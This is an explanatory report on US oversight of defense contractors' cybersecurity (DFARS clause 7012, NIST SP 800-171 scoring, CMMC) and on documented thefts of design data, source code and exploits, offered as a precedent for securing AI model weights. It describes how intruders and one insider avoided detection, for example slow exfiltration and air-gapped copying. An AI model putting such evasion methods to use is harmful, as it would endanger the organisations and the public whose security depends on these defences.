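# How well government-supervised defense contractors have secured sensitive software

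## How the government supervises contractors' security

Defense contractors are companies that design, build and maintain military equipment for a government. Much of that equipment now depends on software, and much of the software is stored on computers that the companies own and run. In the United States, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) writes security rules into its contracts, and several public bodies are responsible for checking that companies follow them. This arrangement's record of keeping sensitive software out of rivals' hands now matters for AI too, because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have begun to work under government contracts. The defense industry is the obvious precedent for judging whether such contracts would keep the labs' models secure.

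Sensitive software here means any code or technical data whose theft would help a rival state or a criminal group. Source code, the human-readable text of a program, can show an adversary how a radar picks out a target and so how to fool it. Design data consists of the drawings and engineering files for a weapon. Simulation codes predict how a weapon will behave without anyone firing it, and hacking tools let anyone who has them break into other people's computers. AI adds model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let their holder run a model without its developer. It also adds autonomy code, which lets a drone, vehicle or weapon perceive, decide and act with little human direction. A thief takes only a copy of any of these, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft for years.

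### The two tiers

US supervision has two tiers, and the dividing line is whether the government has classified the information.

A company that wants classified work must first become a cleared contractor. The government investigates its ownership and senior managers, and the staff who will see the material need personal clearances. They do the work at approved sites, on approved networks separate from the company's ordinary business networks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, approves those networks and inspects the sites. The rules for all of this are in the National Industrial Security Program's rulebook.

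The lower tier is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which contractors are required to protect. It includes much weapons design data. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists controlled technical information and naval nuclear propulsion information among the defense categories. CUI usually sits on the company's own network, which no government inspector has to approve before work starts. The company's duties come from its contract instead.

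The central text is clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's purchasing rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS), titled *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It expressly defines technical information to include source code and executable code. The clause applies only to unclassified systems, and only to information that the company receives, develops or holds in support of a Pentagon contract. On those systems, the company must meet at least the requirements in SP 800-171, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The deadline was the end of 2017. A company that keeps controlled unclassified information (CUI) with an outside cloud provider must ensure the provider meets a comparable federal standard.

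The clause also requires the company to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, so an intrusion that goes undetected for a year also goes unreported for that year. The company must then work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder may have reached, send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the government wants to examine them.

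A prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, must extend these duties to its subcontractors by putting the same clause into every subcontract that will involve the protected information. A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the Pentagon. The clause doesn't require it to give the company that hired it anything more than the report's number, so a prime contractor can know that a supplier had an incident without knowing what the supplier lost.

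### How a company scores itself

NIST SP 800-171 contains 110 requirements in 14 families, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's chief information officer. They range from limiting who can log in to escorting visitors. Since November 2020, bidders whose work involves CUI have also needed a score no more than three years old in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database, according to a training summary by DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency.

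The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* describes the full method. The company first writes a system security plan, which describes the network and how it meets each requirement. Without a plan, the company cannot receive a score. It then marks each requirement as implemented or not. Unfinished work gets no credit, so a control that a company has rolled out to three-quarters of its staff counts as not implemented, even if the rest is scheduled. Two requirements allow partial credit, multifactor login (a password plus something else, such as a token) and encryption.

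The company starts from 110 and subtracts points for every unmet requirement:

- 5 points if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or to exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of it
- 3 points if the damage would be specific and confined
- 1 point if the effect would be limited or indirect

These weights are the Pentagon's own, as NIST does not rank its requirements. Forty-four of them can cost 5 points, fourteen cost 3 and fifty-one cost 1, which comes to 220 + 42 + 51 = 313. The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − 313 = −203. (The remaining requirement is the security plan, which has no point value.)

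Take a hypothetical maker of drone software that falls short on five requirements.

| What is missing | Requirement | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multifactor login covers administrators and remote users but not other staff | 3.5.3 | 3 |
| No periodic scans for vulnerabilities | 3.11.2 | 5 |
| No control over removable media such as USB sticks | 3.8.7 | 5 |
| Staff have more access than their jobs need | 3.1.5 | 3 |
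| No protection for the confidentiality of stored CUI | 3.13.16 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

The company scores 110 − 17 = 93. If it has no written plan for closing the gaps, it fails a sixth requirement, worth 3 points, and its score drops to 90.

This company's score of 93 looks respectable, even though an engineer there could read unencrypted source code unrelated to the job and carry it out on a USB stick. A company with seventeen separate one-point gaps, such as unsynchronised clocks or missing privacy notices, would also score 93. A buyer could not use the database to tell the two companies apart, because it records only the total and not the result for each requirement.

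The weights are also somewhat poorly suited to preventing software theft. A contractor loses 1 point each for failing to control where CUI flows within and out of its network, to separate duties so that no one person can do harm alone, and to train staff to spot insiders who misuse the access they were given. The 5-point requirements mostly cover basic measures that keep outsiders from getting in and moving around. That priority is defensible for a typical supplier, but less so for one whose most valuable possession is a set of files that many of its own engineers can read.

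Some security gaps don't stop a requirement from counting as met. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency", such as a software update that invalidates an encryption product's certification, counts as implemented if the company has a plan to fix the problem and is making progress. The Department of Defense sets no standard limit on how long "temporary" may last. Equipment that can never meet a requirement, such as a specialised machine tool, also counts as compliant if the security plan describes the exception. Such rules are probably unavoidable in factories and laboratories, but they give companies considerable discretion in assessing their own compliance.

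The Pentagon assigns "Low" confidence to a self-assessment because the company generated the score. In a "Medium" assessment, government staff read the security plan and look for descriptions that do not meet the requirements. In a "High" assessment, they verify the controls, preferably on site, by examining scan results, inventories and settings or by watching a demonstration. Even then, the assessors do not need access to the network, and nobody tries to break in. All three assessments measure how much of a list of required controls the company has put in place. They do not estimate which attackers the company could keep out, which the research organisation RAND tries to grade with its security levels for AI developers.

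### CMMC, the plan to check the scores

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for verifying that contractors have implemented these requirements, according to the notice of the final rule, the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). As designed, the programme has three levels, and the Pentagon office that needs the work picks the level for each contract.

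| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Non-public contract information that is not CUI | 15 basic ones | The company | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company or a private assessment firm, depending on the contract | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI for the most critical programmes and technologies | 24 more, from the stricter NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors | Every three years |

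At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. For Level 2, the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) keeps the weights of 5, 3 and 1 points.

The older rules required a company to post a score but set no minimum, so −50 met the requirement as well as 110 did. The most important change under eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) is that a company needs a passing result before it can win a contract that specifies a CMMC level. At Levels 2 and 3, it may start with certain gaps still open, but its status expires if it doesn't close them within 180 days.

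Private firms carry out assessments because the Pentagon needs so many, and the rule presents CMMC as a workable way to handle that volume. The firms must pass a government assessment of their own systems. Nobody may help assess a company that they helped prepare for CMMC within the previous three years. The contractor still has to obtain the assessment from one of these firms, so the usual worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit also applies.

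Before any Level 2 assessment, the company also specifies which parts of its network are in scope. Machines that cannot handle CUI and are separated from those that do are out of scope. Test equipment and industrial control systems are in scope, but at Level 2 the assessor reviews only how the security plan treats them. A software developer's assessment therefore depends heavily on whether its build servers and test rigs are in scope.

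Level 3 requires a security operations centre that runs around the clock, a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, active searches for intruders who have already got past the defences, and penetration tests at least once a year, in which specialists attack the system to find its weak points. Level 2's 110 requirements do not include penetration testing.

The Pentagon planned to introduce these requirements in four phases over three years, beginning with self-assessments. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have generally required certification by a private firm for the contracts that need it, but the Pentagon suspended the phase in July, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

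### Who checks what

Contracting offices, which award and manage the Pentagon's contracts, make the first check. Their instructions, which share the clause's title, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, require them to confirm before an award that the database has a current score for each relevant system. They only have to check that the score exists, which they can do without knowing anything about the network being scored.

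The Defense Contract Management Agency's assessors carry out Level 3 assessments and can re-examine a company whose status is in doubt. Contractors must give the government access for Level 3 assessments, and if the assessors disagree with a company's recorded status, their result prevails.

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside government departments, examine both the contractors and the offices that supervise them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews whole programmes for Congress. Both can publish embarrassing findings and recommend changes, but neither can order a company to fix its network.

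The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has long overseen how contractors protect classified information. In May 2018 the Pentagon also made it the lead agency for overseeing their protection of controlled unclassified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that DCSA had not begun that oversight as of February 2019, more than a year after the DFARS cybersecurity clause began requiring full compliance.

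### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

Nuclear weapons design follows a third arrangement. The government owns the laboratory and its equipment, and hires a company, a university or a consortium to run it and employ the staff. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006 and belongs to the consortium that runs it today. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia.

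The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, supervises these laboratories. It keeps its own staff at each one and ties part of the operator's fee to a yearly evaluation. Formally, this is tighter control than a weapons maker faces on its own premises, since the agency also owns the sites. The simulation codes at the laboratories are among the most closely guarded software that any contractor handles. If security has failed there too, putting more government staff near the software is unlikely to be enough.

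Most of the public evidence, however, concerns the CUI tier. DCSA does not publish its findings on individual cleared sites, and the details of thefts from classified networks are often classified. The public evidence comes from foreign intrusions into contractor networks, criminal cases against insiders and unlawful exporters, government audit reports, companies' self-assessments and lawsuits over false ones, and tests in which authorised attackers try to break into military systems.

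## Foreign intrusions into contractor networks

Foreign hackers have been copying design data and source code from defense contractors since at least 2007. US investigators have mostly blamed China, which denies it. The known losses come almost entirely from companies' ordinary business networks, where contractors keep controlled unclassified information (CUI), rather than from the separate networks that the government approves for classified work. Most of the well-documented cases predate the end of 2017, the deadline for meeting the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. These cases are evidence of how contractors protected valuable software before detailed requirements applied, and only the later cases are relevant to whether the requirements have helped.

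### QinetiQ North America, 2007 to 2010

QinetiQ North America, the US arm of a British defense company, worked on military robots, drones and satellites, and on software that US special forces used in the Middle East. Its Technology Solutions Group, which was responsible for drones and robots, kept its source code and engineering data on the company network.

Nearly everything public about the break-in at QinetiQ comes from a Bloomberg News investigation of May 2013. The reporters drew on internal files from HBGary, a security firm that QinetiQ had hired. The hacking collective Anonymous had broken into HBGary in 2011 and published the files. According to Nextgov's *PLA wiretaps Bond-like defense contractor in U.S*, the leak included hundreds of emails and dozens of reports that were never meant to be public. *China Tied To 3-Year Hack Of Defense Contractor* (Schwartz, 2013) notes that the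 reporters also interviewed investigators who had worked for QinetiQ. The trade-press stories about the case all draw on Bloomberg's, so their agreement adds little. QinetiQ did not reply to several outlets that asked for comment, so the public account mainly reflects the investigators' side. Still, the emails are better evidence than the public usually gets, because security engineers wrote them privately while they were fighting the intruders.

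In December 2007 an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service gave QinetiQ its first warning, that hackers had stolen data from two employees' laptops. The agent had found the theft during a separate investigation and apparently didn't mention that the hackers were also attacking other contractors, according to The Register's *'Chinese' attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor* (2013). QinetiQ gave its forensic investigators only a few days. It acted as if the problem were confined to those two employees and treated further attacks over the following months as isolated incidents, according to *Company Hit By Chinese Hackers Still a Trusted Fed Supplier*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. When NASA warned that hackers were attacking it from a QinetiQ computer, the company still did not connect the incidents.

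In 2008 investigators found that someone in the car park of a QinetiQ building in Waltham, Massachusetts, could get onto the corporate network over unsecured Wi-Fi. The intruders probably didn't need the Wi-Fi, because they stole more than 13,000 internal passwords in their first two and a half years, according to Softpedia's *QinetiQ is one of the 30 companies targeted by the Comment Crew* (2013). The passwords let them move between machines as employees would.

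The largest documented theft came in 2009. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese hackers drained secrets from top US military and spy contractor* reported that hackers spent 251 days that year in at least 151 laptops and servers, cataloguing the Technology Solutions Group's source code and engineering data. They took about 20 gigabytes before anyone stopped them. CRN's *Chinese Attackers Infiltrate Defense Contractor, Steal Sensitive Military Technology* attributed that figure to an internal damage assessment, which equated the loss to 1.3 million pages.

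The hackers sent the data out in small packets to avoid detection by the company's filters. This worked because the daily volume was small. Twenty gigabytes over 251 days is about 80 megabytes a day, or roughly half a megabyte a day for each of the 151 machines, less than an employee sends by emailing a few photographs. At 40 bytes to a line, 20 gigabytes would hold 500 million lines of source code, far more than a robot's control software is likely to need. Schwartz and The Register reported terabytes in total, but even the smaller figure is enough to hold all the code that the division is likely to have had. Phil Wallisch, an HBGary engineer, told Bloomberg that all of the company's code and trade secrets were gone.

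In March 2010 the hackers logged in through QinetiQ's remote access system, which required only a password. The security firm Mandiant had spotted this weakness months earlier and recommended a simple fix, which QinetiQ ignored. In four days the hackers went through at least 14 servers, focusing on the Pittsburgh office, which specialised in advanced robotics. They also took an inventory of weapons technology and source code across the whole company, which could guide later thefts.

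QinetiQ then hired HBGary and Terremark, another security firm, to clear the intruders out. HBGary found malicious software almost at once, but the investigators quarrelled. HBGary's monitoring program malfunctioned, and many employees deleted it because it slowed their computers. The network stayed clean for only a couple of months before the FBI told QinetiQ of another breach. Investigators also found that Russian hackers had been stealing from the company for more than two years through a secretary's computer, apparently in a separate operation.

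By the end of 2010 the Chinese group had almost complete control of the network, and the investigators concluded privately that the group had taken everything it wanted. Terremark's Christopher Day told Bloomberg that there was "virtually no place we looked where we didn't find them." The hackers had reached the computers of the chief operating officer and of dozens of engineers and software architects. One of the engineers specialised in the software embedded in the chips that control the company's military robots.

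QinetiQ's investigators identified the group as the Comment Crew. Mandiant had said in February 2013 that this group was Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army, but Chinese officials denied this. The Register pointed out that nobody had explained how the investigators identified the group.

In April 2012 the PLA showed a bomb disposal robot that resembled QinetiQ's Dragon Runner. POGO treated the resemblance as proof that China had used the stolen data. The resemblance is suggestive, but small tracked robots with an arm and a camera tend to look alike. Comparing the two robots' code would be more useful, but nobody has published it. Jim Butterworth, HBGary's chief information security officer, doubted that stolen plans alone were enough to build a weapon, because the thief lacks the test results and the experienced staff. "They stole our recipe books but now have to steal the cooks,"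 he told CRN. His argument is good for parts that a factory must machine to fine tolerances, but weaker for source code, which already contains much of the staff's knowledge.

Several press accounts call the stolen data classified, but contractors are supposed to keep classified work on separate networks that nobody can reach from home or a car park, so the accounts may be wrong or the company may have broken the rules. Some of the engineers whose machines the hackers entered held security clearances, but that does not make the contents of their office computers classified. The more specific descriptions, such as "highly sensitive weapons-systems technology" in the 2010 inventory, fit unclassified but valuable technical data. Schwartz also listed codes that could help an enemy identify where the Army had deployed its helicopters and how ready they were to fight.

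The government took little public action. The FBI, the Pentagon and Navy investigators all opened inquiries, but their results are unknown. The State Department continued to allow QinetiQ to handle sensitive defense technology. In 2010, while the intruders were still active, the Pentagon paid the company for advice on countering cyberespionage. An HBGary vice president mocked the award in one of the leaked emails. In May 2012 the Department of Transportation awarded QinetiQ a $4.7 million cybersecurity contract. POGO complained in 2013 that nobody had yet held the company accountable.

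An assessor applying today's requirements would have found several of QinetiQ's faults. Multifactor login is now worth up to 5 points in a contractor's self-assessment score, and the car-park Wi-Fi would also have failed. The requirements would have done less to keep the company from treating each warning as a separate event, or its managers from disregarding expert advice. Those failures probably did more damage than any missing control, because they let the intrusions continue for three years.

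### The F-35

Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the F-35 stealth fighter, with Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems as its main partners and many smaller suppliers. There is strong evidence that hackers stole the F-35's design data, but it is much less detailed than the evidence about QinetiQ.

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had repeatedly broken into the F-35 programme and copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*, six current and former officials confirmed the break-ins to the newspaper. The intruders got in through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. They encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could tell that a great deal of data had been taken, but not which data. The most vital systems, such as flight controls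 and sensors, were on networks physically separate from the internet.

Lockheed Martin said it believed the newspaper was wrong to report successful attacks. Its chief financial officer, Bruce Tanner, then said more narrowly that the company knew of no breach of classified information. Defense Industry Daily observed that his statement and the newspaper's report could both be true, since a thief can take a great deal of valuable design data without accessing classified files.

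A year earlier, POGO had obtained a report by the Pentagon's inspector general suggesting that unauthorised access at BAE Systems might have compromised F-35 technology. The inspector general withdrew the report in October 2008 for lack of "sufficient appropriate evidence". The report therefore isn't evidence of a theft, though its withdrawal doesn't clear BAE.

Better evidence appeared in January 2015, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. One briefing slide listed what Chinese hackers had taken from the F-35 programme, including designs for several types of radar module and engine schematics that covered ways of cooling exhaust gases, according to The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015). The slide deserves more weight than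 the anonymous officials' statements of 2009 because the NSA wrote it for its own staff, and other documents in the release described how the agency tapped foreign spy services to see what they had stolen. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the accusations groundless.

Some later accounts exaggerate what the slide shows. According to the Washington Free Beacon's fuller account, the 50-terabyte figure covers many programmes, including the B-2 bomber, the F-22 fighter, nuclear submarines and anti-aircraft missiles, so it does not measure the F-35 loss. The Diplomat described the stolen F-35 data as top secret, but the "Top Secret" marking applied to the NSA's slide. A US official told reporters at the time that classified information about the aircraft remained secure.

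Pentagon officials had already made the same distinction in 2013. Frank Kendall, then head of defense purchasing, told a Senate hearing that he was reasonably confident about the F-35's classified information but "not at all confident that our unclassified information is as well-protected" (Alexander, *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*, Reuters). He added that thieves were taking a lot of the unclassified information. Breaking Defense (2013) concluded from the testimony that the losses came from contractors' computers, not from the military's own secrets.

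In the same year, the Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the Defense Department and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses of system design information". Computerworld's *US weapons system designs were reportedly viewed by Chinese hackers* reported that a nonpublic section listed more than two dozen weapon systems whose designs hackers had reached. The board did not say who was responsible, but a US official told ABC News that Chinese hackers had got the information through the networks of private defense companies. The official did not know how far the hackers had penetrated.

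How much China gained is uncertain. The Washington Free Beacon reported that US intelligence agencies believed the stolen secrets had gone into China's J-20 stealth fighter, citing photographs of the two aircraft. Photographs are weak evidence, because any two jets designed to evade radar will look somewhat similar. Kendall's more modest claim, that the thefts let rivals develop their own stealth aircraft faster, is easier to believe.

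### Su Bin and the C-17

From October 2008 to March 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who was later prosecuted, helped two Chinese military officers steal from US contractors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Su owned Lode-Tech, a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses, and had useful contacts across the aviation industry. The conspirators' main known target was Boeing, which built the C-17, a large military transport aircraft.

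The three divided the work. Su named people and companies worth attacking. According to an FBI agent's account, summarised in Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014), the hackers usually got in by emailing a link to malicious code, which gave them access when an employee clicked it. One officer then sent Su lists of the files on the network, and Su marked the ones to take. Su later translated some of the documents, and the group wrote reports for the PLA's General Staff on what it had obtained and why it mattered.

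The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes one such exchange. On 21 January 2010 the officer asked which files were important. Five days later Su sent back a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted, at least 19 of which had names that referred to tests. The hackers needed an aviation specialist to choose files because a large contractor's network holds far more than anyone could quickly download or read. Copying only what a specialist selects also lowers the chance of being noticed.

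The hackers told their superiors that Boeing's internal network was harder to crack than they had expected, and that they had "repeatedly skipped around" inside it to avoid detection, according to The Register's *FBI* (2014). Citing the FBI's complaint, the security writer Pierluigi Paganini reported that they sent the stolen data through at least three countries, deliberately including one on poor terms with the United States. The complaint also described a payment of about $1 million for a team and equipment outside China.

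The group gave conflicting figures for how many C-17 files it stole. One of its reports put the number at 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, while the prosecutors' 2016 filing cited a claim by the group of 85,000. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were reporting to the people who paid them. But one of the file lists in Su's email matched the folders on Boeing's computers in extensive detail, which confirms the theft. For sentencing, the government valued only seven C-17 technical manuals, and put their development cost at between $1.5 million and $1.9 million.

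The group also stole from other companies' projects. It obtained a flight test plan for the F-35 that had taken Lockheed Martin's staff nearly 60,000 hours to prepare, and pictures from a training presentation about the F-22's missile launcher, which the supplier EDO made. Prime contractors share files with partners and subcontractors, so good security at one firm does little to protect a shared document. Prosecutors admitted that, because of this sharing, they could not always tell which company the hackers had robbed.

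In 2014 Boeing thanked government officials for bringing "a potential compromise" to its attention. According to SC Magazine's *The long and winding road*, the company later denied that anyone had successfully broken into its networks. That denial is hard to reconcile with Su's guilty plea, in which Su admitted conspiring to enter Boeing's computers in Orange County, California. The court sentenced Su to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and the defence for 30.

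Kidwell reports in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history published by the Air Force's investigators, that much of the stolen material was neither classified nor export-controlled. But together the files allowed China to reverse-engineer many aircraft components and save much time and money on research and testing. A system that labels documents one at a time tends to miss this risk, because someone who collects thousands of harmless-looking files may learn something that no single file contains.

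One part of the case may have involved classified data. Su wrote that documents on another weapon, which the court papers call only "Project A", had "the highest-level classification we have seen" in US military materials. Su was trying to impress the Chinese military, and he may have meant a restriction short of formal classification. Prosecutors quoted the phrase to prove that Su knew the work was military, but did not say how the government had labelled the documents.

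### Lockheed Martin and the stolen login tokens

In 2011 Lockheed Martin reported that it had stopped an attack that began with a theft from its supplier, the American security company RSA. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing login code. Contractors used these codes for the second check that QinetiQ lacked. In March RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about the tokens. Lockheed detected an attack on its network in May, and RSA confirmed in June that the attackers had used the stolen information.

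Lockheed said that it had lost no customer, programme or employee data. Steve Adegbite, one of its security directors, later said that the intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including a token, and that Lockheed's analysts at first thought the account belonged to a new colleague. They became suspicious when the intruder tried to reach data unrelated to the supposed colleague's job.

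This account is Lockheed's own, and outsiders cannot verify that nothing got out. It is plausible because Adegbite admitted that the analysts had nearly missed the intruder, and because RSA confirmed the awkward part. The second login check, which QinetiQ had neglected to require, failed here, so a contractor that relied on it alone would have let the attacker in. Lockheed's staff caught the intruder because they knew what normal work looked like and were watching for departures from it. That takes a skilled security team, which most of Lockheed's suppliers could not afford.

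### Small suppliers

In 2016, hackers broke into the network of an Australian company involved in developing the F-35 and had access for at least three months (Morris, 2017, *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor*). The company had only one person in its IT department. The hackers took detailed schematics and other data on the F-35 and other vehicles and munitions. The F-35 programme said that none of the data was classified, but US export law restricted it. The hackers used a tool called China Chopper, which is common among Chinese groups, though Australian officials did not name a culprit.

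The company had these files because a modern aircraft needs parts from hundreds of specialist suppliers, which cannot make them without drawings. An attacker who wants the drawings can target whichever supplier is easiest to break into. More security at Lockheed Martin itself would not have helped, and a supplier's only IT employee, who also has other duties, has little chance of keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

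The US Navy had a similar loss two years later. In June 2018 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed US officials, that Chinese government hackers had broken into a contractor's computers that January and February. The contractor worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a research and testing centre in Rhode Island. The hackers took a large amount of data on submarine warfare, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines. The data was on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials said the material could count as classified if combined.

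The same problem had arisen with the C-17 files, but this material was more sensitive. The breach also came just after the deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171. The officials did not name the contractor or say how the hackers got in, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the company had failed to meet the requirements or had met them and lost the data anyway. The second possibility would reflect far worse on the Pentagon's approach.

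### The warnings of 2022

In February 2022 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Russian state hackers had been regularly targeting cleared contractors since at least January 2020. The hackers went after large and small firms, whose work included weapons development, aircraft design and software. They guessed passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited known flaws that the companies had not fixed. In several cases they kept their access for at least six months.

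The agencies reported that the Russians had obtained unclassified but sensitive information, including companies' proprietary data and export-controlled technology. They did not report any loss of classified data. So these companies could pass the government's checks for classified work and still lose technical data from their unclassified networks, which those checks do not cover.

A second advisory, in October 2022, described one defense company that CISA had helped between November 2021 and January 2022. Several hacking groups had probably been inside its network at once. At least one had reached the company's email server as early as January 2021, about ten months before CISA began work. The hackers moved through the network with a freely available toolkit and used a custom program to copy out sensitive files. The agencies did not establish how the hackers first got in.

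These advisories are more reliable than most press reports because the agencies had direct access to the evidence. However, they leave out the companies' names, most of what the hackers took, and the companies' self-assessment scores, which would have been the most useful detail for judging the rules. The advisories do show that four years after the deadline, foreign spies could still spend months inside a defense company's network, and that fairly ordinary methods were often enough to get in.

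### What the cases have in common

Outsiders often noticed intrusions before the contractors did. Navy investigators, NASA and the FBI all warned QinetiQ, and the government alerted Boeing. So in practice, the 72-hour reporting rule depends partly on the government's ability to spot stolen American files abroad and tell the owner. The government can also handle these warnings badly, as when the Navy agent's first warning to QinetiQ apparently left out the attacks on other contractors.

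The intruders usually had access for months. They spent 251 days in QinetiQ's machines in one stretch, at least three months at the Australian supplier, and six months or more at several of the companies in the 2022 warning. A defence that relies on catching a large, sudden transfer is poorly suited to stopping someone who can take a little every day. Long access is especially damaging for software because the thief can keep collecting new versions as the engineers write them.

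Subcontractors were a common weak point, but not the only one. Hackers reached F-35 data through suppliers, and the Australian case is a clear example. But they also breached Boeing, one of the largest defense companies in the world, and QinetiQ, which had enough money to hire several specialist security firms. Better protection for small suppliers would close the easiest routes, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a large company that ignores its advisers.

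Judging by public accounts, classified data stayed fairly secure, probably in large part because it was kept on separate networks. Officials denied that any was lost in the F-35 and Australian cases, and the 2022 advisories mentioned no such loss. However, those officials had an interest in denying losses, and a successful theft from a classified network is the least likely kind to become public. Unclassified losses also matter when the files include source code or a complete set of engineering drawings.

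These cases don't show how often contractors fail. Journalists and prosecutors pick out serious cases, so a contractor that repels every attack won't appear among them, and neither will one whose intruder nobody has found. This selection may partly explain why the reported intrusions lasted so long, since an intrusion stopped on the first day rarely makes news. The better-documented cases are also older, so they can't show whether contractors have improved since 2017. Even the fullest account, that of QinetiQ, became public only because Anonymous happened to break into one of the company's security firms.

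## Insiders, unlawful exports and foreign staff

Separate networks seem to have kept foreign hackers away from most classified data. They protect much less against insiders, and they don't help when a company itself exports software or brings in foreign staff to work on it. These losses are better documented publicly than intrusions, because a guilty plea comes with an agreed account of the facts.

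### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Trenchant is a unit of L3Harris, a large American defense contractor. Its researchers look for flaws in phones, browsers and other common software, and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break in. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't fix. Trenchant sells its tools to the US government and a few close allies.

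Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, joined one of Trenchant's predecessor firms by 2016 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. By then he had been selling the company's tools to a Russian broker for two and a half years. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted stealing eight exploit components, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The judge sentenced him to 87 months in February 2026, though prosecutors had asked for nine years.

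*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, from the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, is the fullest public account and draws on the court papers. In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. Prosecutors said he chose the broker because it paid the most. The contract for the first tool was worth $240,000, another in late 2023 $2 million, and the last, in June 2025, $500,000. The contracts totaled more than $4 million, of which he collected about $1.3 million.

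Operation Zero also agreed to pay him to keep the exploits working. When a software maker fixes the flaw that an exploit relies on, the exploit may stop working until someone rewrites it. In one case, the deal included at least three months of such support at $10,000 a month. These terms give a seller a reason to keep going back to the employer's network for the latest version.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see all the network's data and the logs of everyone's activity on it. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how he copied code onto a portable hard drive at the offices in Washington and Sydney. He moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker in encrypted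 form. Before the FBI caught him, he told agents that this was the most likely way for someone to steal the code without setting off an alarm.

The theft lasted more than three years mainly because nobody at Trenchant noticed it. In October 2024, thirty months after the first sale, the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an inquiry and had Williams supervise the employee who ran it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had used an air-gapped device to go online.

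In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that Trenchant was suspending him, supposedly for moonlighting. The company later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that it suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while someone else took the blame, though the court papers do not establish that he framed the developer. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, thought it noteworthy that the thief had led the search for the leak.

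The FBI had meanwhile begun its own investigation, which took about nine months. Williams sent the broker his last known batch of code days before agents interviewed him on 2 July 2025. On 6 August they confronted him with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed. The U.S. Department of Justice says his transactions continued after the FBI interviewed him, though given the dates Zero Day reports, these may have been payments for code he had already sent.

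Closer attention to his finances might not have exposed him sooner. He spent more than $700,000 on holidays and bought a Porsche, a Tesla and a large collection of watches, some of them fake. But Trenchant paid him over $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, including more than $775,000 in 2024, so a colleague could easily have assumed that he was spending his salary. His lawyer blamed depression, burnout and money worries, while prosecutors blamed greed. He proved untrustworthy despite his high pay and long career in national security.

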